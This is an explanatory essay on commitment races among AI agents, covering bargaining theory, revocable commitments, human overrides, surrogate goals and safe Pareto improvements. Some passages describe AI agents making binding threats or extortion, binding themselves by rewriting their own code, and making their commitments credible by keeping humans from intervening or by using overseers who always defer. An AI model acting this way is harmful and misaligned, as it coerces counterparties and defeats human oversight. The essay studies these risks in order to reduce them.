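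Each bargainer might still make an aggressive demand, hoping to be stuck with it while the other is free to give in. Dutta shows that for any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the bargainers reach an impasse with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen took this further in 2008. In their model, a bargainer's commitment to an incompatible demand holds or fails with a fixed probability, so the bargainer does not choose whether to stand by it. Both sides then demand everything they are bargaining over.

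Suppose two bargainers are dividing a pie worth 10 points. If both are free to compromise, they get 5 points each. If one has made a commitment that holds and the other is still free to compromise, the committed bargainer gets all 10.

| Chance that a commitment holds | Neither tries | Tries alone | Stays out while the other tries | Both try | Chance of impasse if both try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
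| 30% | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.55 | 9% |
| 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 81% |

In both rows, trying to commit is better than staying out, whatever the other bargainer does. So both try, even with the 90% device, and end up with less than a fifth of what they would have without it. If the device never failed, a bargainer who expected the other to claim everything would gain nothing by trying, and would stay out if trying had even a slight downside. A nearly perfect device may therefore produce more conflict than a perfect one.

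This result has limits. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that Ellingsen and Miettinen allowed commitments only before the negotiations began. The bargainers in the example also lose only the pie if they reach an impasse. If each lost another 20 points, a bargainer with the 30% device who expected the other to try to commit would do better not to try.

The risk of impasse also depends on how commitments can fail. Dutta considered bargainers who might lose any amount, from a little to a lot, by backing down, and who learn almost exactly how much each would lose before deciding whether to concede. If A demands 90% of the pie and won't move, B will concede only if it would lose less than the remaining 10% by doing so. If A demands 60%, B will concede if it would lose less than 40%. Asking for more makes B more likely to stand firm, which gives A a reason to ask for less. Dutta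 found that this removes the risk of impasse if both sides turn out to have the same amount to lose, or if their potential losses are independent and tend to be at least as large as they would be if every amount were equally likely.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), reviewing earlier theory in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that models generally predict an efficient agreement when everyone knows from the start what backing down would cost. Commitment then affects only who gets what. A deposit of a publicly known size may therefore be safer than a sealed program that usually holds but sometimes fails. Another way to make commitments reversible is to have them wear off over time. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found that two sides then start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses.

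Agents could also give up the power to commit. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) describes a game in which players can restrict their own actions over several rounds for a small penalty, or bind themselves without penalty to make no further commitments. If one player is about to commit to a single action, the other can't do worse by giving up its own power to commit, since it avoids the penalty and can still choose its best reply. Therefore, at most one player commits in any two-player game with two actions each and no ties.

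That would prevent a crash in Chicken, though one driver would still get 8 points and the other 2. The result also covers only equilibria in which the players do not randomise over commitments, so each correctly anticipates whether the other will commit. It does not rule out a crash between two drivers who each wrongly expect the other to yield.

### Whether capable agents would see the trap

One objection is that an agent clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the race rewards agents for committing while they know less, so they may not yet be clever in the relevant ways. He hoped that any system rash enough to accept the argument would also accept other bad arguments and prove harmless, but he did not want to count on it.

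He responded similarly to the point that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. An AI system might bind itself permanently by changing its own code, which people cannot do. It might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about its reputation. People also do fight when no authority restrains them.

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the objection in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, arguing that committing first helps only against agents that respond badly to it. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one commits to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it accepts the offer with a probability slightly below five sixths. The first agent can then expect slightly less than the $5 it would have received by asking for a fair share.

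This policy removes the reward for committing first, but when the first agent makes the demand anyway, the second expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always agreeing. About one time in six, both get nothing. Yudkowsky thought this loss was worth accepting because an agent known to follow the policy would rarely face such demands.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He said Yudkowsky's agent was not a consequentialist in the narrow sense he had meant, and agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well. But he was not confident that developers would build such agents. Standard accounts of rationality recommend choosing the best response to whatever the other side has done. An AI system might start out reasoning that way and get caught in a race before it could improve itself.

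Others in the discussion doubted that Yudkowsky's policy would work against agents with their own ideas of fairness. An agent convinced that $6 is its fair share might see the refusals as bullying and commit to punishing them. If both sides use the policy, it limits the damage, since two agents with slightly different standards would lose part of the $10 instead of retaliating against each other. It offers less protection against an agent that has committed to answering every refusal with something worse.

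Yudkowsky agreed that the problem had a basic structure he didn't know how to resolve. He had only described what a solution would need to do. Kokotajlo later became fairly optimistic that advanced AI systems would cooperate at least as well as people do. He argued that agents have much less reason to commit to bullying if they expect many others to resist it. He still considered the problem one of his top priorities, partly because AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might copy people's mistakes.

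### Updateless agents

Some researchers hope to avoid the race by designing "updateless" agents. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Suppose Column sees Row throw out the steering wheel. An ordinary agent would swerve, but an updateless one might go straight, because Row would have kept the wheel if Row had known that Column had this policy. An updateless agent doesn't need to hurry to commit, since it will later act as if it had made every commitment that would have looked wise at the start.

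It is hard to tell which policy would have looked wise. Suppose a fraction f of other drivers would keep their steering wheels if they knew that Column never yielded, and the rest would throw theirs out regardless. Never yielding gives Column an expected payoff of 5f − 20(1 − f). Always yielding gives it 2, because every driver will take advantage of it. Never yielding is therefore better only if f is above 88%.

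An agent that starts out thinking f is 80% will always yield, but at 90% it never will. If Column starts out at 90%, and Row is convinced from the start that nearly everyone yields and so always throws out its wheel, the two crash. Each has still followed the best policy given its starting beliefs.

Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. An agent cannot work out every consequence of a policy before adopting it, so it still has to decide how long to think first, and the race to commit gives it a reason to think less.

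*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that an updateless agent can plan to let some later information affect its choices, but must decide in advance which information to allow. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently and may fail to coordinate. The post finds no convincing reason to expect most superintelligent systems to end up with compatible beliefs or standards of fairness. Updatelessness may therefore protect an agent from exploitation by anyone who can predict its policy, but it does not ensure that two updateless agents will have compatible policies.

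### A solution that its author came to doubt

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would face no real time pressure to commit. The post is mainly about systems that influence one another through prediction and simulation, perhaps without ever making contact. It argued that such a system could think for as long as it liked, provided it did not look at the other side's commitment before making its own. The other side would do the same, and since neither could gain by threatening an opponent that wasn't looking, both would choose moderate demands. The post also proposed small, graduated punishments so that slightly incompatible demands would not end in disaster.

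A commenter on Kokotajlo's post had suggested something similar for the game of Chicken. One driver could put on a blindfold so that the other would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is also a kind of commitment. Both drivers might put on blindfolds and go straight, each expecting the other to be watching.

Within days, the 2025 post's author began to doubt the solution. One worry was that a system planning its own commitment might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so be influenced by it after all. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

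The author then found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose A refuses all threats, except from opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about this exception. The exception lets A avoid a pointless fight without giving anyone who knows about it a reason to make threats. But if many agents reason this way, an agent benefits from binding itself early, without thinking about how others will respond, so the race to commit before thinking starts again.

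The author concluded that commitment races might remain a serious problem. The graduated punishments might keep a small clash from becoming a disaster, but they would give no reason to expect the two sides' demands to be close together. Another participant suggested that agents would learn to distrust opponents that seemed to have bound themselves innocently, and would refuse their demands too. The author thought this might be a better answer, but was less certain than before that the race would end fairly.

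### Whether anyone has observed such a race

It is unclear whether a commitment race has ever taken place among AI agents. The experiments with joint contracts could not have produced one, because no agent could bind itself alone, and the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises could not make their threats binding. The closest real cases may be contests over the order of blockchain transactions, but a program that front-runs a trader exploits the trader's commitment rather than making one to force the trader to give way.

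Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people play a modified Ultimatum Game with €12. If the responder refused the proposed split, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half the money or slightly more.

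When both people could make irrevocable commitments at the same time, their demands could have clashed, but they clustered around an equal split. In this setting, the power to commit made bargaining more efficient. After some practice, people who could commit lost almost none of the money, while people playing without commitments still lost some through refusals.

People in the experiment had a small sum to divide and an obvious fair way to divide it. AI agents that have learned from human writing might also favour equal splits, but an equal split is a less useful guide when the parties value different things or disagree about what each is entitled to. A direct test would let AI agents choose when to bind themselves and how much to learn about the other side first. Researchers could then see whether rewarding early commitment makes the agents think less, and whether their commitments conflict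 more often when no equal split is available.

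## Commitments that can be revoked

In a game of Chicken, a driver can't win by throwing out the steering wheel if there is a spare under the seat. But if fitting the spare were expensive, the driver would do it only in an emergency. An AI agent whose commitments are expensive to revoke might likewise keep its ordinary promises and still be able to break one to avoid a disaster.

### Putting a price on backing down

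Economists model such a commitment by attaching a cost, k, to breaking it. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) uses these costs to study how two sides divide a prize. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) uses them to study which of two sides manages to commit. The fine in the promise game is one such cost.

Suppose both drivers in Chicken have thrown out their wheels, and each would lose 20 points in a crash. Breaking a commitment loses an agent k points. A driver who is sure the other will keep going gets 2 − k by backing down and −20 by carrying on, so it backs down if k is below 22. As with the fine, the seller in the promise game delivers if k is above 1. If k is between 1 and 22, the seller therefore keeps this promise and the driver has a reason to avoid this crash.

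| Commitment | Payoff from honouring it | Payoff from breaking it, before paying k | It holds if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers after being paid | 2 | 3 | Above 1 |
| Threatener punishes a refusal | −1 | 0 | Above 1 |
| Blackmailer with a buyer sells the stolen data | 1 | 0 | Anything, even 0 |
| Driver carries on towards another who won't yield | −20 | 2 | Above 22 |
| Threatener causes a disaster that costs it 100 | −100 | 0 | Above 100 |

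Any penalty for revoking a commitment large enough to keep the seller honest also makes the threat to punish a refusal credible. A penalty between 1 and 22 points therefore rules out only threats that an agent would lose many points by carrying out, just as a cap on fines would. This range depends on the numbers in these examples, and other numbers would give a different range or none. If the seller could gain 30 points by cheating, no single penalty would both keep it honest and let the driver back out.

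An exit can also undermine a commitment to resist threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. It may sacrifice some lives now to build a reputation that saves more later. If the state can easily abandon this policy whenever lives are at stake, terrorists have more reason to take hostages.

### Who should back down

The limit of 22 assumes that a driver knows the other won't yield. If both can back down, each would prefer the other to do it, so they are playing Chicken again. If they decide at the same moment and nothing indicates which of them should yield, each carries on with probability (3 + k)/25 in the symmetric equilibrium. When k is 2, this probability is 20%, so both carry on and crash 4% of the time.

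The exit also makes drivers less afraid to throw out the wheel. As before, the table assumes that a driver who kept the wheel swerves for one who threw it out.

| Cost of backing down | Chance that each throws out the wheel | Chance of a crash | Each driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way back | 12% | 1.4% | 4.64 |
| 12 | 22% | 1.7% | 4.35 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.6% | 3.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 4.0% | 2.40 |

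When k is 2, a driver expects 2.4 points from a collision but only 2 from keeping the wheel and swerving, so both drivers always throw out their wheels. In this equilibrium, an exit that deducts between 1 and 22 points makes crashes more common than having no exit. The drivers need a way to decide who will use the exit.

In Caruana and Einav's model, each side announces what it will do when a fixed deadline arrives. It can change its mind as often as it likes, but each change costs more as the deadline approaches, until neither side would pay for another. In their main example, a firm threatens to fight a rival that is thinking of entering its market. Fighting would cost the firm 3 points compared with letting the rival in, and cost the rival 10 compared with staying out. The cost of a change passes 3 before it passes 10, so the firm would be locked into fighting while the rival would still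 gain by backing out. The rival foresees this and stays out from the start, so the firm never has to fight.

Caruana and Einav proved the published result closest to the limit in the first table. In this entry game with equal switching costs, the threat keeps the rival out unless fighting would cost the firm more than it would cost the rival. The threat game is not identical to theirs, but the same comparison favours the threatener, who loses 1 point by punishing, while the target loses 2 points more by being punished than by giving in.

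Their results on commitment races are more encouraging. When two players can both revise their plans often enough, the outcome almost never depends on who moves first. Gradually increasing the penalty for backing down could therefore remove the reward for rushing to commit. Some perfectly symmetrical games are exceptions, and Chicken with two identical drivers appears to be one of them. The order of moves can also matter when there are three or more players.

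### The temptation to raise the price

Agents may not want a moderate k. Muthoo found that a bargainer's share rises with its cost of backing down from a demand. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) gives the example of a union leader who may lose his job if he accepts less than he publicly demanded. That risk can force management to concede.

Dutta's model also shows why demanding too much can backfire when commitments are revocable. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 points, and a side that backs down loses one extra point for every point it concedes. If A demands 8, B can demand 5, so their demands exceed the total by 3. B would get 2 − 3 = −1 by backing down, which is worse than the 0 it gets from an impasse, so B stands firm. A would get 5 − 3 = 2 by backing down, so A concedes.

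In equilibrium the two sides make compatible demands, and each gets between 3.3 and 6.7 points. If A's penalty rises to 3 extra points for each point conceded and B's stays at 1, A gets between 6 and 8. Each principal therefore has a reason to raise its own agent's penalty, and if everyone does so, the commitments may become practically irrevocable. A platform could prevent this by setting the same penalty for everyone, as long as agents couldn't add penalties elsewhere.

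Making commitments very weak doesn't remove the advantage either. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies commitment devices that hardly ever bind. Its example is the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour law. In July he accepted an €86 billion rescue that crossed almost all of his "red lines". In Tatur's model, both sides start with slightly incompatible demands and nearly always compromise, but the side whose device binds more often still gets the better deal.

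### The boomerang protocol

*Boomerang*, a proposal written in response to Kokotajlo's work on commitment races, uses a mandatory delay instead of a price. Agents make their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it for free until then.

Suppose the delay is 60 seconds. Row throws out its steering wheel at second 1. Column hasn't seen this and throws out its own at second 2. Before its deadline, each driver sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. A decision may depend on what happens to a commitment with an earlier deadline, but not a later one. So Column can decide to withdraw unless Row does, while Row keeps its commitment. Row gets 8 points, Column gets 2, and nobody crashes.

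The seal stops Column from proving early that it will never back down. Such proof might frighten Row into withdrawing, so if drivers could give it, they would race to do so. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, which makes showing the decision to an opponent self-defeating.

Both drivers would still hurry to commit, since the first to do so gets 8 points. If they are equally fast, each expects 5 points, compared with 4.64 when commitments can't be revoked. If one has a slightly faster connection, it gets 8 every time. The delay also gives agents time to discover whether their commitments conflict, which is useful when two systems have committed to different standards of fairness.

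An extra rule lets the first driver make its decision depend on a later offer. In the proposal's example, the first driver would get 10 points and the second would lose 20 by swerving into a shrubbery. During the delay, the second driver offers to stop, admit defeat and give the first driver 1 point if the first also stops. The first driver then ends up with 11 points and the second with −1.

This bargaining could start a new race at the deadline. The first driver can keep rejecting offers, hoping for a better one, and a rejection that comes too late leaves no time for another offer. The proposal suggests a cut-off for new offers and a minimum wait before rejecting one. Another race could start just after the commitments appear, because an agent that seals its decision immediately is probably not planning to withdraw. A ban on sealing decisions too soon would prevent this.

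Other ways around the protocol are harder to block. An agent could state its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it, which would make the statement believable before the deadline. It could also build a reputation for never withdrawing. Requiring anonymity would prevent that but would also erase good reputations.

One commenter objected that a revocable commitment is only a statement of intent, and that the first driver would prefer a binding one. Another replied that the first driver loses nothing by using the protocol, because its commitment becomes final while the second driver can still withdraw. This reply holds if both drivers have to use the protocol, but if the second can bind itself permanently elsewhere, the first has a reason to do the same. The proposal's author agreed that committing elsewhere might be too easy, and that preventing it would take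 an enormous amount of cooperation.

The protocol does little to prevent coercion. Once the delay ends, a threat binds as firmly as a promise. The threatener also chooses when to make its threat, so it will usually commit before its target can commit to refusing.

### Changing the deal together

An exit lets one side leave without the other's agreement, whereas renegotiation requires that agreement. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to develop agents that can keep commitments as circumstances change, perhaps with algorithms that learn to renegotiate fairly and openly when necessary.

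Suppose the seller in the promise game has irrevocably committed to delivering, and a supply failure then lowers the seller's payoff from delivery by 10 points. Delivery would leave the buyer with 2 points and the seller with −8. If the buyer instead releases the seller in return for 4 points, the buyer ends up with 3 and the seller with −1. Both do better than they would with delivery, and the buyer still had good reason to trust the original promise.

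Renegotiation would also affect threats. Suppose the threatener has committed to punishing a refusal and can cancel only if the target agrees. If the target refuses, punishment would take 6 points from the target and 1 from the threatener, so cancelling it saves them 7 in total. If they share this saving equally, the target pays the threatener 2.5 points, so it would rather refuse and renegotiate than pay the 4 points demanded at the start. But extortion still earns the threatener 2.5 points, and a threatener who could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer might get almost 6.

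### When a person can intervene

A human override is a way out of a commitment that the agent doesn't control. People could use it to correct mistakes that no contract anticipated, but a principal could also use it to cancel its agent's promises. Hammond and colleagues point out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene.

Some evidence suggests that people see threats this way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some versions of the warning said that an automated system would launch nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and others left the launch to people.

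All three samples provided at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. The public, but not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending than a vague warning did, so a state that used them might provoke the opposition it wanted to deter. The respondents were judging an imaginary crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that states adopt such systems.

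One compromise would be to let people override an agent for a penalty known in advance. For example, a firm could forfeit a deposit of 2 points whenever it stopped its agent from delivering. That would be enough to protect the buyer in the promise game, and the firm could still intervene to prevent a loss of 20 points. The deposit would not stop cheap threats, for the same reason as before.

People also need time to use an override. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when interactions between AI systems go outside set limits. They cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading was temporarily halted. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would also give overseers time to intervene.

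Overseers who can revoke a commitment may not do so. Hammond and colleagues cite research going back to 1999 on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to automated systems. Their examples include the operators of the Patriot missile system, who trusted it. They add that AI might help to correct some human flaws.

An overseer who defers to an agent makes its commitments more credible and its mistakes harder to stop. Suppose the overseer cancels a punishment with probability h. The target then expects to lose 6(1 − h) by refusing and 4 by giving in, so it gives in unless the overseer cancels more than a third of punishments. An extortionist could therefore comply with a rule requiring human oversight, and still make effective threats, by employing an overseer who nearly always defers to the agent.

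## Commitments that make threats less harmful

Exits and human overrides do little to stop threats that a party can carry out at little loss to itself. Some researchers have therefore looked for commitments that the parties could make themselves, so that clashes are rarer or less damaging.

### Naming a split

In a game of Chicken where both drivers can throw out their steering wheels, each expects 4.64 points. They share 10 points when they don't crash, but they crash 1.44% of the time. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda suggests that two sides in this position make "careful commitments", where each commits to fight only if the other rejects a stated split, rather than to fight unless the other gives way. If both state an equal split, each gets 5 points for certain, which both prefer to the contest. Any other split that gives each side more than 4.64 points would also work.

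Careful commitments can still clash if the two sides state different splits. Suppose each commits to fight unless it gets 5.2 points. Each offers the other 4.8, which is better than 4.64, but they cannot both have 5.2, so they crash. If careful commitments clash with probability c and otherwise give each side 5 points, each expects 5 − 25c. That is more than 4.64 only if c is below 1.44%, so careful commitments have to clash less often than the drivers would have crashed without them.

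Two sides with different notions of fairness would clash far more often than that. In the dispute over computing time, for example, A and B would inevitably clash if one committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other to the Nash solution. The research agenda acknowledges that a single take-it-or-leave-it split is brittle and suggests committing to a bargaining procedure instead, such as taking turns to make offers. The sides would then have to agree on the procedure.

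An equal split also appeals only to a side that expects less than 5 points without it. A driver convinced that the other will yield expects 8. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both drivers are this confident, no agreement will appeal to both. A less confident driver also has a reason to pretend to be more confident.

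### Refusing just often enough

Under Yudkowsky's policy for dividing $10, an agent that thinks $5 is fair accepts a demand for d dollars, where d is more than 5, with a probability just below 5/d. The other side therefore gets less than $5 on average if it demands more than $5, whether or not it agrees that $5 is fair.

| Other side demands | Agent accepts just under | Agent expects | Average loss to both |
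|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Small disagreements therefore waste little money. But the policy deters only a side that is trying to make money. If A believes it is owed $6.67, it may keep demanding that amount. B then refuses a quarter of the time, so on average A gets $5, B gets $2.50 and $2.50 is lost. The same loss recurs in every deal they negotiate, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

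Refusing hurts the target more when it faces a threat. In the threat game, a committed threatener gains 4 points if the target gives in and loses 1 by punishing a refusal. To make the threat unprofitable, the target has to give in less than 20% of the time. If it gives in at just under that rate and the threatener makes the threat anyway, the target loses about 5.6 points on average, compared with 4 if it always gave in. This policy is therefore worthwhile only if it deters more than about 29% of threateners. It can't deter a threatener that committed before learning of it. And if a blackmailer gains by selling the stolen data, carrying out the threat isn't a loss, however often the target refuses.

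### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to make the punishment harmless when a threat fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Alice cares most about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, Alice changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and she makes sure Bob knows. If the sphere is a slightly more attractive target for Bob, he threatens to make one instead of threatening her life. Alice gives in as often as she would have to a death threat, so Bob has no reason to object to the change.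 But if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere instead of killing her.

People can't easily change their values like this, but a developer might build such a goal into an AI agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned.

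Suppose the target in the threat game refuses half of all threats. It loses 4 points when it gives in and 6 when it is punished, for an average loss of 5. If the target has a surrogate goal, so that the punishment falls on something its principal doesn't value, the average loss drops to 2. The threatener's average gain is 1.5 in both cases.

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. People usually infer what an agent values from how it uses its resources, but an agent that devoted many resources to preventing platinum spheres would have fewer left for its real goals. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this as a genuine conflict unless developers can make an agent's goals visible in some other way. Once Alice adopts the surrogate goal, she also has a reason to keep it secret, because Bob can't threaten a goal he doesn't know about.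 Announcing the change is therefore easier before she makes it.

The commitment has to bind the agent's principal as well as the agent. A firm that doesn't care about platinum spheres would rather let one exist than give up 4 points to prevent it, so it will want to override its agent as soon as a threat arrives. A threatener that foresees this will threaten something the firm does value.

A surrogate goal can also provoke extra threats. Making a sphere is legal, unlike killing someone, so people who would never have threatened Alice's life might threaten to make spheres. In the example, the surrogate cuts the target's average loss per threat from 5 points to 2, so it stops being worthwhile if threats become more than two and a half times as common.

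Making the surrogate less attractive to threaten is also risky, because Bob may then threaten Alice's life anyway or punish her for adopting the surrogate. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate that is about as easy to threaten as the original goal, and remains so as circumstances change. He suggests adopting it before any policy of refusing threats, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

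The right balance is hard to find when Bob knows things that Alice doesn't. Suppose Bob would lose 1 point by punishing the original goal, but Alice can't tell how much he would lose by making a sphere. If she gives in to 60% of sphere threats instead of 50%, Bob will prefer to threaten her with a sphere as long as he would lose less than 2.25 points by making it. But she then loses an average of 2.4 points per threat instead of 2.

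Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them in the same way, by adopting a second surrogate goal, and then a third to protect the second. Each new goal has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. If each substitution made her give in 10 percentage points more often, then after five substitutions she would give in to every threat, and Bob's average gain would have risen from 1.5 points to 4. Yudkowsky, who came up with a similar idea independently, thought this instability defeated it. Baumann thinks Alice could avoid the instability by committing not to change her values again, though he concedes it is unclear how she would do so without blocking changes she might need for other reasons. He expects updateless agents to have less trouble, since they could follow the best policy from the start without changing their values.

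A surrogate goal can also fail in other ways. Bob might threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere to increase the pressure, so Baumann suggests a goal that leaves room for bigger threats, such as one where larger spheres are worse. Bob may also prefer a death threat if Alice's relatives want her to live but have each chosen a different surrogate, because it puts pressure on the whole family, while a sphere threat puts pressure only on her.

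### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement extends this idea to disputes in which both sides might fight. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defined the concept for principals who send representatives to play for them and can't predict how they will play.

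In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative, who may bring an army and who either demands the desert or holds back. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | Both bring armies | Neither brings an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only A demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only B demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

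If only one country brings an army, it gains 5 points and the other loses 5. Each country therefore does better with an army whatever the other does, so both bring one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat conflicting demands as if they were still worth −3 to each side. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decision about whether to demand the desert. Every outcome has the same value as before except war, which is replaced by a harmless dispute worth 1 point to each country.

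Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. The instruction can't hurt either country, even if one thinks war is likely and the other thinks it is impossible. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the instruction removes a 6.25% chance of war and raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

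The representatives have to keep treating the dispute as a disaster. If they knew it was harmless and acted accordingly, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1 point. A country that would have demanded the desert while its rival held back would get 1 point instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't affect how the representatives play. They also assume that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. This last assumption could fail if names or history matter, as when one option stands out because of its name.

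Each country's instruction also has to depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that both countries can achieve this in a program equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each at least its minmax payoff. In some games, only one side has to bind its representative. In their example, two robots share a resource, and one guards it because the other would steal it. If the second robot's owner can commit it not to steal, the first no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain however the robots settle their other disagreements.

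The desert game has unused harmless actions, because the representatives would never have left their armies at home, but Chicken has none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in games like Chicken, most earlier kinds of commitment allow no safe improvement unless one agreed result is at least as good for everyone as anything that could have happened.

One proposal is to let the players sell a bet on the outcome. In the Chicken game used here, each driver would write down "straight" or "swerve" instead of driving. If both write "straight", they both swerve in reality but pay an outsider 25 points each, which leaves each with −20, as in a crash. After any other result, they pay each other whatever is needed to match the original payoffs. An outsider who thinks there is a 1.44% chance of receiving the 50 points will pay up to 0.72 points for the bet in advance. At that price, each driver receives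 0.36, which raises their expected payoff from 4.64 to 5 points, and nobody crashes.

The scheme assumes that the drivers can afford to pay and that money can stand in for the harm of a crash. The outsider must also have no influence over them, since it would gain 50 points by provoking a clash. The drivers must not learn the price until they have played, because they would infer from a high price that somebody expects a crash.

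### Whether each side would agree to one

Parties may fail to adopt a safe improvement even when all of them would gain from it, because one side might worry that accepting would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem using programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time.

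| Both choose | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, nobody meets. To avoid this, each principal could add a renegotiation step to its assistant's program. The new program first works out which slots the two original programs would have chosen. If those slots differ and both new programs propose slot 3 as the fallback, it chooses slot 3. Otherwise it keeps its original choice.

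The renegotiation step changes the result only when both programs accept the same improvement. So a principal can't do worse by adding it, whatever the principal believes about the other side, provided the other side won't treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each principal is certain the other side won't do this. Since the step might make no difference, they also assume that principals include it when they expect to do equally well either way.

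The principals could still disagree about which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on what the other program offers. Under similar assumptions, each principal is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides at least the minimum they would get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1 point each. A program can safely offer outcomes that give the other side only this minimum, because they give the other side no reason to hold out against outcomes the program's principal prefers. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the two sides may get no more than this minimum.

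In Chicken, the minimum is the 2 points a driver gets by swerving for one who won't. Replacing a crash with 2 points each could leave both drivers worse off by changing what they do beforehand. If both know about the replacement, throwing out the wheel gives a driver 8 points if the other driver keeps theirs and 2 if not, while keeping it gives 5 or 2. Both therefore throw out their wheels and get the guaranteed 2 points each, compared with 4.64 when crashes were real.

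A commitment that makes threats less harmful is safe only if expecting it doesn't make anyone more aggressive. A surrogate goal may help if the agent adopts it before any bargaining starts, because the agent then really cares about the thing under threat when it decides what to demand. In the renegotiation model, each side would have to set its original demands as if a clash would lead to real conflict, and the other side would have to be able to check that it had.

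DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the programs can read each other exactly, both sides submit them at the same time, and everyone knows the payoffs. They leave open what happens when one side moves first, since its willingness to renegotiate might then reveal private information. Language models and public ledgers don't fit these conditions well. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding case, in which the parties make commitments that others can check afterwards, such as disarmament.

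Better commitment tools may also make it harder to agree on an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to choose among them, because the players could argue over who should receive the gains.

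### Who needs the device

All these remedies depend on credible commitment, so withholding commitment devices from AI agents would rule them out. An agent that refuses unfair offers has to turn down money it would rather take. A firm has to let its agent pay to prevent something the firm doesn't mind, and two countries have to leave their armies at home even though either could win by bringing its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning a territory as a war would, but Powell observed that the loser of such a lottery still has to hand over the territory.

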